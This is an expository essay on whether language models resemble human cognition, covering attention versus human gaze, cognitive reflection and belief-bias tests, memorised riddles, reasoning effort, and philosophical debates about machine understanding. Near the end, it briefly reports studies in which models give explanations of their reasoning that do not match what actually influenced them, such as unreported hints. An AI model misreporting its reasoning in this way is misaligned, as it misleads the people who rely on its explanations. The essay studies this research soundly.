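If the two kinds of attention had a lot in common, we might expect models and people to attend to the same parts of a picture or sentence. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) tested this with pictures in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They showed people a blurred picture and a question about it, and had them sharpen the regions they needed to answer it. They then ranked the regions by human attention and by the attention maps of the best models of the time, and correlated the rankings. The models did not seem to attend to the same regions as the people.

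A correlation between a model's attention map and a person's is hard to interpret unless we know how well people's maps correlate with each other. If two people's maps correlate at 0.35 on average, a model that reaches 0.30 is nearly as close to a person as another person is. If people's maps correlate at 0.80, a model's 0.30 is poor. It also matters how the human data were collected, because people deliberately choose which regions of an image to sharpen but often move their eyes without deciding to.

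For text, researchers usually compare attention weights with eye-tracking data, such as how long readers look at each word. Readers' eyes move differently depending on why they are reading, so *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) takes the reader's task into account. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) reviews this work and finds varied results. Some studies use early layers and others use the last layer, and they measure agreement in different ways.

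In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), how closely a model's attention matched human reading depended on the layer. The study correlated each layer's attention with reading measures taken while people read answers written by language models. In encoder models, which process text in both directions, the first layer correlated best with the reading measures. In most decoder models, the first layers correlated poorly, and the middle and upper layers correlated best. However, *Through the Looking Glass*, a review of eye tracking and language models by Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026), cites recent work in which the time people spent looking was most strongly related to earlier layers.

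*OASST-ETC Dataset* uses each model's best-correlating layer for its later analyses, which is reasonable for finding a useful signal but overstates how closely the model's attention resembles human gaze. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers were related to gaze, and their measured correlations varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest correlation would still be expected to reach about 0.10 if the layers varied independently, and somewhat less if they resembled each other.

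Model attention and human gaze can correlate strongly without selecting words in the same way. People look longer at words that are rare or hard to predict, and a model's vectors also reflect how common and predictable words are, which can produce the correlation. Velichkovsky and colleagues mention a study by Frank in which some apparent effects of meaning on reading disappeared once predictability was taken into account. They also report that the word probabilities of larger models can match human reading times less well than those of smaller ones, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better match for human reading. They call the analogy between attention and gaze useful for method but "cognitively hazardous if taken literally."

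### Why agreement with people doesn't make a map faithful

An attention map that agrees with human gaze is plausible, but like the invented highlights of Jacovi and Goldberg, it isn't necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might correctly answer that a man in a street scene is holding an umbrella, and its map might highlight the umbrella even though the answer came mainly from the wet pavement. Suppose the model gives the same answer when the man is holding a walking stick. People would look at his hand, so scoring maps by their agreement with people would penalise a map that correctly showed the pavement as the source of the error.

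Developers can also increase the agreement by training models further on eye-tracking data. Velichkovsky and colleagues describe work by Dini and colleagues in which this made models resemble human readers more closely. Gaze data can improve performance on some tasks too. But training a model's attention map to resemble human gaze doesn't make the map a better record of how the model reached an answer.

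Recent studies look at individual heads, so they can test whether the human-like ones do the important work. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head? Not the Ones that Compute* (2026) compares 17 language models with recordings of people's brain activity and eye movements during a task involving patterns. For each head, it measures whether patterns that produce similar outputs in the head also produce similar brain responses. Attention that favoured novel items followed the changes in human gaze in every model tested, and attention that favoured repeated items did the opposite. The study also removes heads from the models, and concludes that the human-like heads are not the ones that do the computation.

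There is similar evidence from models that describe pictures. *Gaze Heads* (2026) scored the 1,152 heads in one of these models by how closely they follow the region being described. Most scored 0.05 or less, because they attended to text or spread their weight thinly over the picture, but a small group scored far higher, some above 0.5. These high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers, where steering the model's visual attention also worked best, which suggests that they matter to what the model describes.

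Gaze heads aren't the only heads that matter, however. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies heads involved in several steps of describing a picture and checks how many are among the top 100 in the published ranking of gaze heads. The top 100 included 23 of the 32 heads that read the next region of the picture, where about 3 would be expected by chance. It included 4 of the 16 heads that relay information and none of the 16 that help choose the language of the answer, so a search for heads that look where the description points would have missed all of that last group.

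## Whether models answer by something like human intuition

Psychologists call a judgement intuitive if it comes quickly and the person can't report the steps that led to it. Someone may hear a friend say hello on the phone and know at once that something is wrong, without being able to say how. A language model can also answer a question without writing out any steps, and many researchers have compared such answers to intuition. The heads whose attention looks human may not be the ones that matter most to the model's answers, but the model as a whole could still reach those answers roughly as people do.

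### Two systems, in people and in models

The comparison draws on dual-process theory, which says that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic, while System 2 is slow and takes deliberate effort. Wason and Evans proposed one of the first explicit versions of the theory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the two names famous.

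When the theory is applied to language models, a direct answer counts as System 1 and a chain of thought as System 2. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, argue that a model produces each word automatically but can reread what it has written, much as people use a notepad. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to write a chain of thought before answering, as combining both kinds of thinking. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) counts immediate answers and short chains as intuition, and long chains as deliberation.

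Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, doubt that two systems are needed, because a single transformer can give both biased and logical answers, depending on the task and the prompt. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, object to evaluating language models as if they were people. Even Hagendorff and colleagues say that they use words like "intuition" for convenience and that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways from humans.

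Psychologists also disagree about whether people have two systems. Kahneman himself called them "fictitious characters", as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber began with a dual-process theory but later rejected the idea that intuition and reasoning are different kinds of mechanism. So saying that a model "uses System 1" may compare it to something people don't have.

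A model could resemble people a little by giving the same answers, more by making the same errors, and most by following the same procedure. Matching correct answers is weak evidence of a shared procedure, since a calculator and a child both get 56 for 7 × 8. Shared errors are stronger evidence because there are usually many ways to be wrong, though two quite different procedures can still produce the same error.

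### The price of a rice cooker

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an earlier version of the same study, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) asked GPT-3 what a rice cooker costs if it and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The problem is a variant of a well-known item from the cognitive reflection test (CRT), a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer.

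Here the tempting answer is $160, because 200 − 40 = 160. But then the food processor would cost $40, which is $120 less than the rice cooker. If the rice cooker costs r dollars, the food processor costs r + 40, so

r + (r + 40) = 200

and r = 80. GPT-3 answered $160.

A random guess would rarely be exactly $160, so the error suggests that GPT-3 replaced the problem with an easier one, as people are thought to do. Hagendorff and Fabi tested this by leaving out the "more than" phrase, so that the food processor costs $40 and $160 is correct. GPT-3 got all the price problems right in this form, so it apparently subtracted whether or not the phrase was there.

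This still doesn't explain why the model subtracted. The network might never have brought "more than" to the position where it computed the answer. It might have done so, but the much more common pattern of subtracting a known price from a total might have had a stronger effect. Or it might have learned the wrong answer from texts about the original bat-and-ball problem. Any of these would produce $160. Telling them apart would require intervening inside the network, and Hagendorff and Fabi changed only the text.

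### Cognitive reflection problems

The published study used 150 new problems modelled on the CRT. Some were about prices. Others were about quantities that double, such as a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, but it is tempting to say 30. A third type invites people to complete a series: if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines must surely need 100 minutes to make 100. (They need 5.)

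Hagendorff and colleagues compared ten OpenAI models with 455 people. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-4, told to answer as briefly as possible | 88 | 10 | 2 |

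The human results are typical of such problems. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a preprint of the study, reports that 41 per cent of answers were correct in an earlier study of 3,428 people.

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the problems. GPT-3 understood them well enough to give the intuitive wrong answers they were designed to elicit, and did so more often than people. Writing out the algebra helped it avoid those answers, although it often made other mistakes instead. ChatGPT-4 hardly needed written steps and was right 88 per cent of the time without them.

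Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the newer models have better intuitions. Some psychologists now think that people who do well on such problems may also get the right answer on their first thought. But if direct answers count as intuition whether they are right or wrong, no direct answer could be evidence against the analogy. Hagendorff and colleagues also argue that GPT-3's tempting errors "can only stem from a system-1-like process", because the model lacks the mechanisms for any other kind. That follows from classing everything in a forward pass as System 1, but one pass can contain intermediate steps. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified the state as Texas within the pass that produced the answer, Austin.

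GPT-3 could also learn to avoid the traps from examples. After it was shown seven solved problems about doubling, its accuracy on new ones rose from 12 to 92 per cent. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to people developing an intuition through practice. However, subtracting one from the total time solves every problem of this type. If asked when the cave was a quarter full, a model that had learned only this shortcut would answer 59 days instead of 58.

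Hagendorff and colleagues ran similar tests with questions that contain a false assumption, to rule out weak arithmetic as the explanation. One question asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. GPT-3 accepted the false assumption in such questions 72 per cent of the time, in this case by naming Antoni Gaudí without pointing out that the church is in Barcelona. The researchers counted such an answer as intuitive only if the model, asked separately, gave the church's correct location. So GPT-3 could produce the fact it needed to correct the mistake but didn't use it. ChatGPT-4 identified 88 per cent of the false assumptions.

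On other classic tests of human bias, most models' mistakes looked less human. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most wrong answers didn't come from the bias the task was designed to reveal. Errors that did come from that bias were most common in GPT-3.5, at 21.7 per cent of all responses. GPT-4 gave the most human-like responses overall, 73.3 per cent, but this figure includes correct answers.

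### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but it sounds fine because roses are flowers. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form with a false conclusion, such as "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects." In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people wrongly accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

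Lampinen and colleagues wrote twelve new groups of four arguments. The four arguments in each group were about the same three things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and combined valid and invalid forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They gave the arguments to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, without letting the models write any steps. The people and all five models did better when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

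Within each type of argument, the ones that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models. The models were also less confident, as measured by the gap in log-probability between the two possible answers, about arguments that took people longer. These patterns are stronger evidence of a resemblance than a shared average error rate, since two systems could easily have the same average and fail on different arguments.

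The models and people differed more on the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. People often choose D and 3, the two symbols the rule mentions.

Lampinen and colleagues used arbitrary rules like this one and realistic ones, such as that children who are playing games must have finished their homework. Realistic rules helped most of the models. They also helped people, though mainly the slowest 15 per cent. Overall, people did no better than chance, which is one in six when choosing two cards out of four. The models were generally more accurate. They chose the two mentioned cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F. So the content of the rule affected both,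 but they didn't make the same mistakes. (The models' mix of errors depended somewhat on how the researchers scored their answers.)

Newer models do better than people on this task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with a human control group in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were significantly more accurate in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

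Belief bias has become small in some models but not in others. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Accuracy averaged 10.8 percentage points higher when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was below 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for the worst.

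These figures probably don't measure belief alone. Half of the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of those arguments as unbelievable, which brought the unbelievable total to 122 of 160. A model that tended to call arguments invalid, whether or not their conclusions were believable, would do well on the invalid arguments in this large group and badly on the valid ones, and would therefore appear to have a belief bias.

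Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always stop it from judging arguments by their plausibility. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to analyse each premise and ignore plausibility, but their chains of thought frequently had the same bias as their direct answers. In one case, a model treated an argument as illogical because birds aren't cows. A chain of thought that worked like System 2 should correct such errors, but here it gave reasons for them. This is closer to Mercier and Sperber's view that human reasoning serves largely to justify ourselves and convince others.

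### Familiar puzzles and imitation

The models might have seen the test problems in training, a serious concern for the original CRT, which has only three problems. Hagendorff and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues therefore both wrote new ones. But changing a bat and a ball into a rice cooker and a food processor leaves the structure easy to recognise. Since texts about the original puzzle usually explain the right answer, familiarity could account for some of ChatGPT-4's success, but it is a less obvious explanation for GPT-3's failures.

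*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested the effect of familiarity by pairing well-known riddles with lookalikes that contain no trick. A lookalike for the CRT's bat-and-ball question would be "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1.00. What does the ball cost?" The obvious answer, 10 cents, is correct, but a model that has memorized the original might answer 5 cents.

Nine current models treated 82.7 per cent of the real riddles and 49.7 per cent of the lookalikes as trick questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually distinguished the two, but each of the others treated more than a third of the lookalikes as trick questions. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. GPT-3 made the opposite mistake, answering trick questions as if they were ordinary ones.

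A model may have learned a bias by imitating people, even if it has never seen the problem it is given. Lampinen and colleagues consider two ways that models could come to share people's biases. Models may copy the faulty arguments that people write down, or models and people may independently develop the habit of relying on prior beliefs because it is useful. Most of what people encounter and write about is believable, so this habit helps people draw correct conclusions and helps models predict text.

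One could test the two explanations by training two models on the same texts, with people's faulty arguments removed from one copy. If the model trained on that copy still showed the bias, copying couldn't be the whole explanation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest experiments of this general kind, but they haven't identified which parts of the training data are responsible for the bias. Neither explanation requires models and people to have the same internal mechanism.

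### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training task alone that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common, even if neither should matter. In their letter-counting test, GPT-4 did far better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. They also had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent.

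GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare versions of them. It translated 42 per cent of sentences correctly into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23 per cent into a rare form. In one example, it could apply the formula for turning Celsius into Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) but failed when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31.

The team then tested o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did much better than earlier ones on rare tasks, often matching its performance on common tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. Differences between common and rare tasks also returned when the team made the tasks harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words that all begin with "i" into alphabetical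 order than into reverse alphabetical order.

A later reasoning model shows some signs of the same tendency. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded a cipher correctly but kept doubting its answer because the result "does not make sense in English." Doubting an odd result is often sensible, even though this one was right. The test was informal and doesn't show how often R1 does this.

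The likelihood of a word or sentence also affects people, for instance when they read. But someone who decodes a message letter by letter has little reason to find a shift of 12 places harder than a shift of 13. GPT-4 did worse with 12, presumably because the 13-place cipher is over 100 times as common in internet text. The training task gives a reason to expect this difference that dual-process theory does not.

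### Logic and belief inside the network

Showing that a model and a person follow the same procedure would require knowing both procedures. Psychologists disagree about the human one, and research on the one models use is at an early stage. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) says that the mechanisms behind belief bias in models are still poorly understood.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues traced circuits inside language models and found mechanisms for judging arguments regardless of their content. But these mechanisms are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), additional attention heads encode beliefs that can interfere with the logical circuit.

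This looks a little like two systems in conflict, but they don't correspond to direct answers and written reasoning, as the usual analogy suggests. Logic and belief both operate within a forward pass, so both can influence a direct answer, and the biased chains of thought show that belief can influence written reasoning too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned to choose between conflicting responses depending on the context. They offer this as a hypothesis to test inside the network.

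The concordance heads in Haiku may be the closest thing to a quick plausibility check. They check whether a banana is yellow, with no clear sign that they first retrieve its color. Nobody has shown that people check colors this way.

### How long people take and how much models write

As the analogy implies, some problems need more steps than a direct answer allows, and writing the steps down helps. In *Think Fast* (2026), models answering without a chain of thought were less likely to get a question right if reasoning models used many tokens on it. The relationship was strongest for o3-mini, with a rank correlation of about −0.7.

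People also take longer on harder problems, so several groups have compared human response times with the number of tokens models write. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Longer problems take longer to read, which could create a correlation by itself, so the study controlled for problem length. It still found that models wrote more on problems that took people longer.

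The number of tokens a reasoning model uses doesn't always track the effort people need. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared the two on invented words and found a positive correlation for o4-mini, but no general correspondence across reasoning models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that a larger reasoning budget didn't bring a model's token use closer in line with human effort, though it tested only two models from one family.

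Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that models and people think alike. A cyclist and a train both take longer to reach a more distant town, though they move by different means. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that people and models both responded to the difficulty of content moderation decisions, but notes that this doesn't establish any connection between their procedures. The number of tokens a model uses also reflects difficulties that people are unlikely to share. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got nearly all of both right.

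A chain of thought can look as though the model has suddenly seen its mistake, especially when it includes a phrase like "wait". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted how often a model wrote such a phrase and also changed its plan. DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 5 per cent of its attempts at a set of maths problems. Across the models and tasks tested, answers after such a change were typically less accurate than other answers. Models may change plans mostly on harder problems, so this doesn't show that changing plans is harmful. But it gives little support to the idea that reasoning models often succeed through flashes of insight.

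### Mistakes the analogy encourages

Anyone who thinks of a model as an intuitive person will probably expect it to find the same things easy and hard as people do. A user who sees a model solve a difficult logic puzzle may trust it with a plain cipher or a simple count. People who do well on the CRT tend to think carefully in general, but a model may do well because the puzzles were in its training data. It is safer to test the model on the task at hand, including some cases where the correct answer looks unusual.

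People may also mistake a model's fluency for confidence. A person who is unsure often hesitates, but a model can produce a smooth sentence whether or not it is right. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the coded form of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That answer is fluent, and nothing in it suggests that the decoding failed. The probabilities that a model gives to competing answers are a better guide to its confidence. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, models tended to be more confident when they were right, though not always.

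A model's account of how it reached an answer can sound like introspection. People's accounts of their intuitions are also unreliable, so the analogy could serve as a warning. But a model has also been trained on a great deal of text about how people think. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 rated deliberate decisions above intuitive ones, much as people did. Their average ratings differed from people's by 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. The study attributes this to the training text, which would also explain how a model can describe careful thinking convincingly without having done any. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 may be an example.

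Reasoning models are somewhat better than other models at reporting what influenced them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested this with hints such as a professor's opinion. It scored how well the models' mentions of a hint matched the hint's actual influence, on a scale where 100 is perfect. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61 on one kind of hint, between 8 and 37 on five others, and 0 on the last. DeepSeek-Chat-v3, which isn't a reasoning model, never scored above 12.

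## From a known mechanism to a claim about understanding

A language model may resemble people in where it attends or in the mistakes it makes, but this doesn't show whether it understands what it reads. Some people therefore argue directly from the mechanism and draw opposite conclusions from the same formula.

### Two arguments from attention

The dismissive argument goes like this:

1. A language model only computes weighted averages.
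2. Nothing that only computes weighted averages understands anything.
3. Therefore, language models understand nothing.

The first premise is false. An attention head computes its weights from the text, and the MLP layers filter their input. A weighted average does neither. One can repair the premise by saying that a model performs only simple arithmetic, such as multiplying, adding and setting negative numbers to zero. But then the second premise must be that simple operations can never combine into understanding, and the attention formula gives no reason to believe that. A computer made of logic gates that each compare two bits can play chess, though no single gate can. So the simplicity of a language model's operations isn't evidence that it lacks understanding, though this doesn't show that it understands anything.

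The generous argument starts from an attention map of a sentence such as "Ana thanked Bea because she had helped":

1. At "helped", a head gives most of its weight to "Bea", the person who helped.
2. A model that reads from the right word grasps what that word contributes to the sentence.
3. Therefore, the model understands the sentence.

The second premise is the weak one here. A head that always attends to the most recent name would produce the same map, but it would attend to the wrong name in "Ana thanked Bea because she was grateful." Induction heads attend to the right places even in sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning. Even if the head does pick out Bea because she helped, the rest of the network still has to use that information, for instance to answer "Who helped?"

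Both missing premises are about understanding, not attention, so they need support from an account of what understanding is.

### The Chinese room, the lookup table and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle defended a premise close to the one the dismissive argument needs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules and returns answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

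The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. His critics can say that there would then be two systems in one head. If Searle's argument works, it applies to every program, including those that don't use attention, so knowing the attention formula doesn't make it stronger or weaker.

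Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk as well as a person just by looking up each reply, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own.

No real language model can be such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Only a tiny fraction of these texts make sense, but the number that do still grows exponentially with length. A model must therefore compress what it learns, though it might do so with shallow statistics about which words follow which.

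In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on words can't learn meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language. In their example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps the line. After listening long enough, it can pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't tell her anything useful because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

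This argument combines a prediction that such a system will fail in new situations with a claim about meaning that could be true even if the prediction were wrong. Neither depends on attention, since both would apply equally to a recurrent network trained on the same messages. The argument applies less clearly to models that learn from images or from the results of running code.

Functionalists hold that the right internal organisation is enough for understanding, whatever the system is made of. They think an internal state is about bridges because of what activates it and what effects it has, and researchers can investigate both. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, describes how divided the field is. It cites a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could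 one day understand language in some non-trivial sense and 49 per cent disagreed.

### Features as concepts

Beckmann and Queloz try to replace the yes-or-no question with a more detailed one. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means seeing how its parts or aspects are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding and propose a mechanism for each:

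| Tier | What the model connects | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature |
| State of the world | One thing with another, as facts | Links between features, and an internal model that changes with events |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A circuit that computes the rule |

Their main example of the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to references in several languages, and to pictures. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present, so it isn't a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

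Correlation isn't enough to make a feature a representation of the bridge. Any system that predicts its data well will contain something that correlates with what produced the data. Beckmann and Queloz therefore also require that the feature help cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, in a way that explains why the model succeeds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three similar conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

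- Information: the activity correlates with the property well enough for a probe to read it off.
- Use: removing the information makes the model worse at the task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the information where it doesn't belong makes the model more likely to treat the input as having the property.

Misrepresentation matters because a state that could never be wrong wouldn't represent anything about the world. A belief about who left a footprint can be wrong in a way the footprint itself can't. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a philosophical theory on which a state can be wrong if its function is to represent something, and a history of selection can give it that function. Mollo and Millière argue that training is such a history.

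When Anthropic's researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described its own physical form as the bridge. This shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge and say false things. It is weaker evidence about how Claude normally uses the feature, because such an extreme value never occurs in ordinary text. A more direct test of the second condition would be to remove the feature when Claude is asked about the bridge and check whether it can still answer.

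Sparse autoencoders, the method used to find this feature, can also mislead. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method sometimes splits one feature into several or picks up statistical artefacts. They cite a paper by Heap and colleagues whose title reports that sparse autoencoders can "interpret" transformers with random parameters. A sensible label is therefore not enough to establish even the lowest tier, and most of the evidence has to come from interventions.

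### A board inside the network

For the second tier, Beckmann and Queloz first cite MLP layers, which can link a feature for the bridge to one for San Francisco. Such links are fixed after training. To show that a model can also track a changing situation, they cite Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without including the board or the rules. Each move turns over some of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who owns a square now.

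Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves even in games that began with an opening left out of its training data. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's vectors. Linear probes did badly, but more flexible ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent.

A sceptic could reply that finding a concept with a flexible probe does not show that the model understands it. A suitable program could find jet streams in a climate model's output, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz have three answers to this objection.

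Their first answer is that the board has a simple encoding. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", and the probes were almost always right. The terms matter because the players alternate. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and no single direction can capture both cases.

Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly reproducing the grid. This is the weakest of the three answers, because Beckmann and Queloz didn't test whether the model uses the arrangement, and Li and colleagues had found traces of a grid even with probes trained on random projections of the moves.

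The third answer is much stronger. When experimenters changed the model's internal record of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it evidently used that record to produce its moves.

This is good evidence against the view that next-token prediction yields only word statistics. It is less of a problem for Bender and Koller, because the moves in Othello fully determine the board, so a system can recover the whole "world" from the text alone. A message about a bear doesn't determine what a bear is in the same way. Beckmann and Queloz warn against generalising from a closed game with 64 squares and perfect information. They also report that the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough.

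### From a table of sums to a rule

The example for the third tier is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained the network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but failed on new ones. It got nearly all the new ones right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as "grokking".

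By then, the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. A number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a frequency, and the network works with the sine and cosine of that angle. To add two angles A and B, it uses the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. Because angles repeat after a full circle, the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

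One frequency isn't enough, because a cosine is nearly flat at its peak. These are the scores for 55 + 71 with two frequencies chosen for illustration:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 40 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.93 | 1.91 |

With frequency 1 alone, 12 is only about 0.002 behind the correct answer. With both frequencies, the closest wrong answer is 10, about 0.09 behind. The trained network combined five frequencies.

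Nanda and colleagues tested this account by disabling the proposed circuit at different points in training, and separately by disabling everything else. The network first memorised the answers to the sums, then developed the circuit while retaining those answers, and finally discarded them. The last step depended on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours compact solutions.

Beckmann and Queloz regard the switch from stored answers to a rule as principled understanding, because the rule unifies many facts and extends to new ones. The switch certainly shows that simple operations can amount to more than a table of examples. But a pocket calculator also applies a general rule for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. One can reply that the network found its rule and the calculator didn't. This makes understanding depend on how a system acquired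 its rule, so an exact copy of the network with hand-written parameters would lack it. Alternatively, one can accept that the calculator has a very limited form of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz's framework fits the second reply, but then "understanding" means less than most people expect.

They also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which would let it find a new rule while solving a problem. They argue that models are weak at fluid understanding, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each require inferring a rule from a few examples. That evidence is out of date, at least for the first version of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5 per cent for that model. We can't tell from the score whether the model finds a compact rule for each puzzle or combines many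 partial ones.

### Crude and refined mechanisms side by side

Finding a good mechanism in a network doesn't mean that the network relies on it for a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix", because memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general rules operate in parallel. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes to 36 + 59 are one example, and Othello-GPT is another. Besides its internal board, Othello-GPT has rules that apply only when someone plays a particular square, and neurons that track the stage of the game and favour moves that are common then.

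Merullo and colleagues looked for this mixture across whole models. They measured how much a model's average error rises when its parameters change slightly. It rises a lot if the parameters serve many inputs, but hardly at all if they store one particular passage. Removing the parameters that store particular passages made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly had little effect on logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text.

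Beckmann and Queloz concede that people use shortcuts too. But they think people differ from language models because they can notice and override their shortcuts, and because they are driven to explain many things by a few principles. They argue that a language model works more like a large committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone. A correct answer from such a committee is less reassuring than the same answer from a person, because we can't tell from the answer which members decided it.

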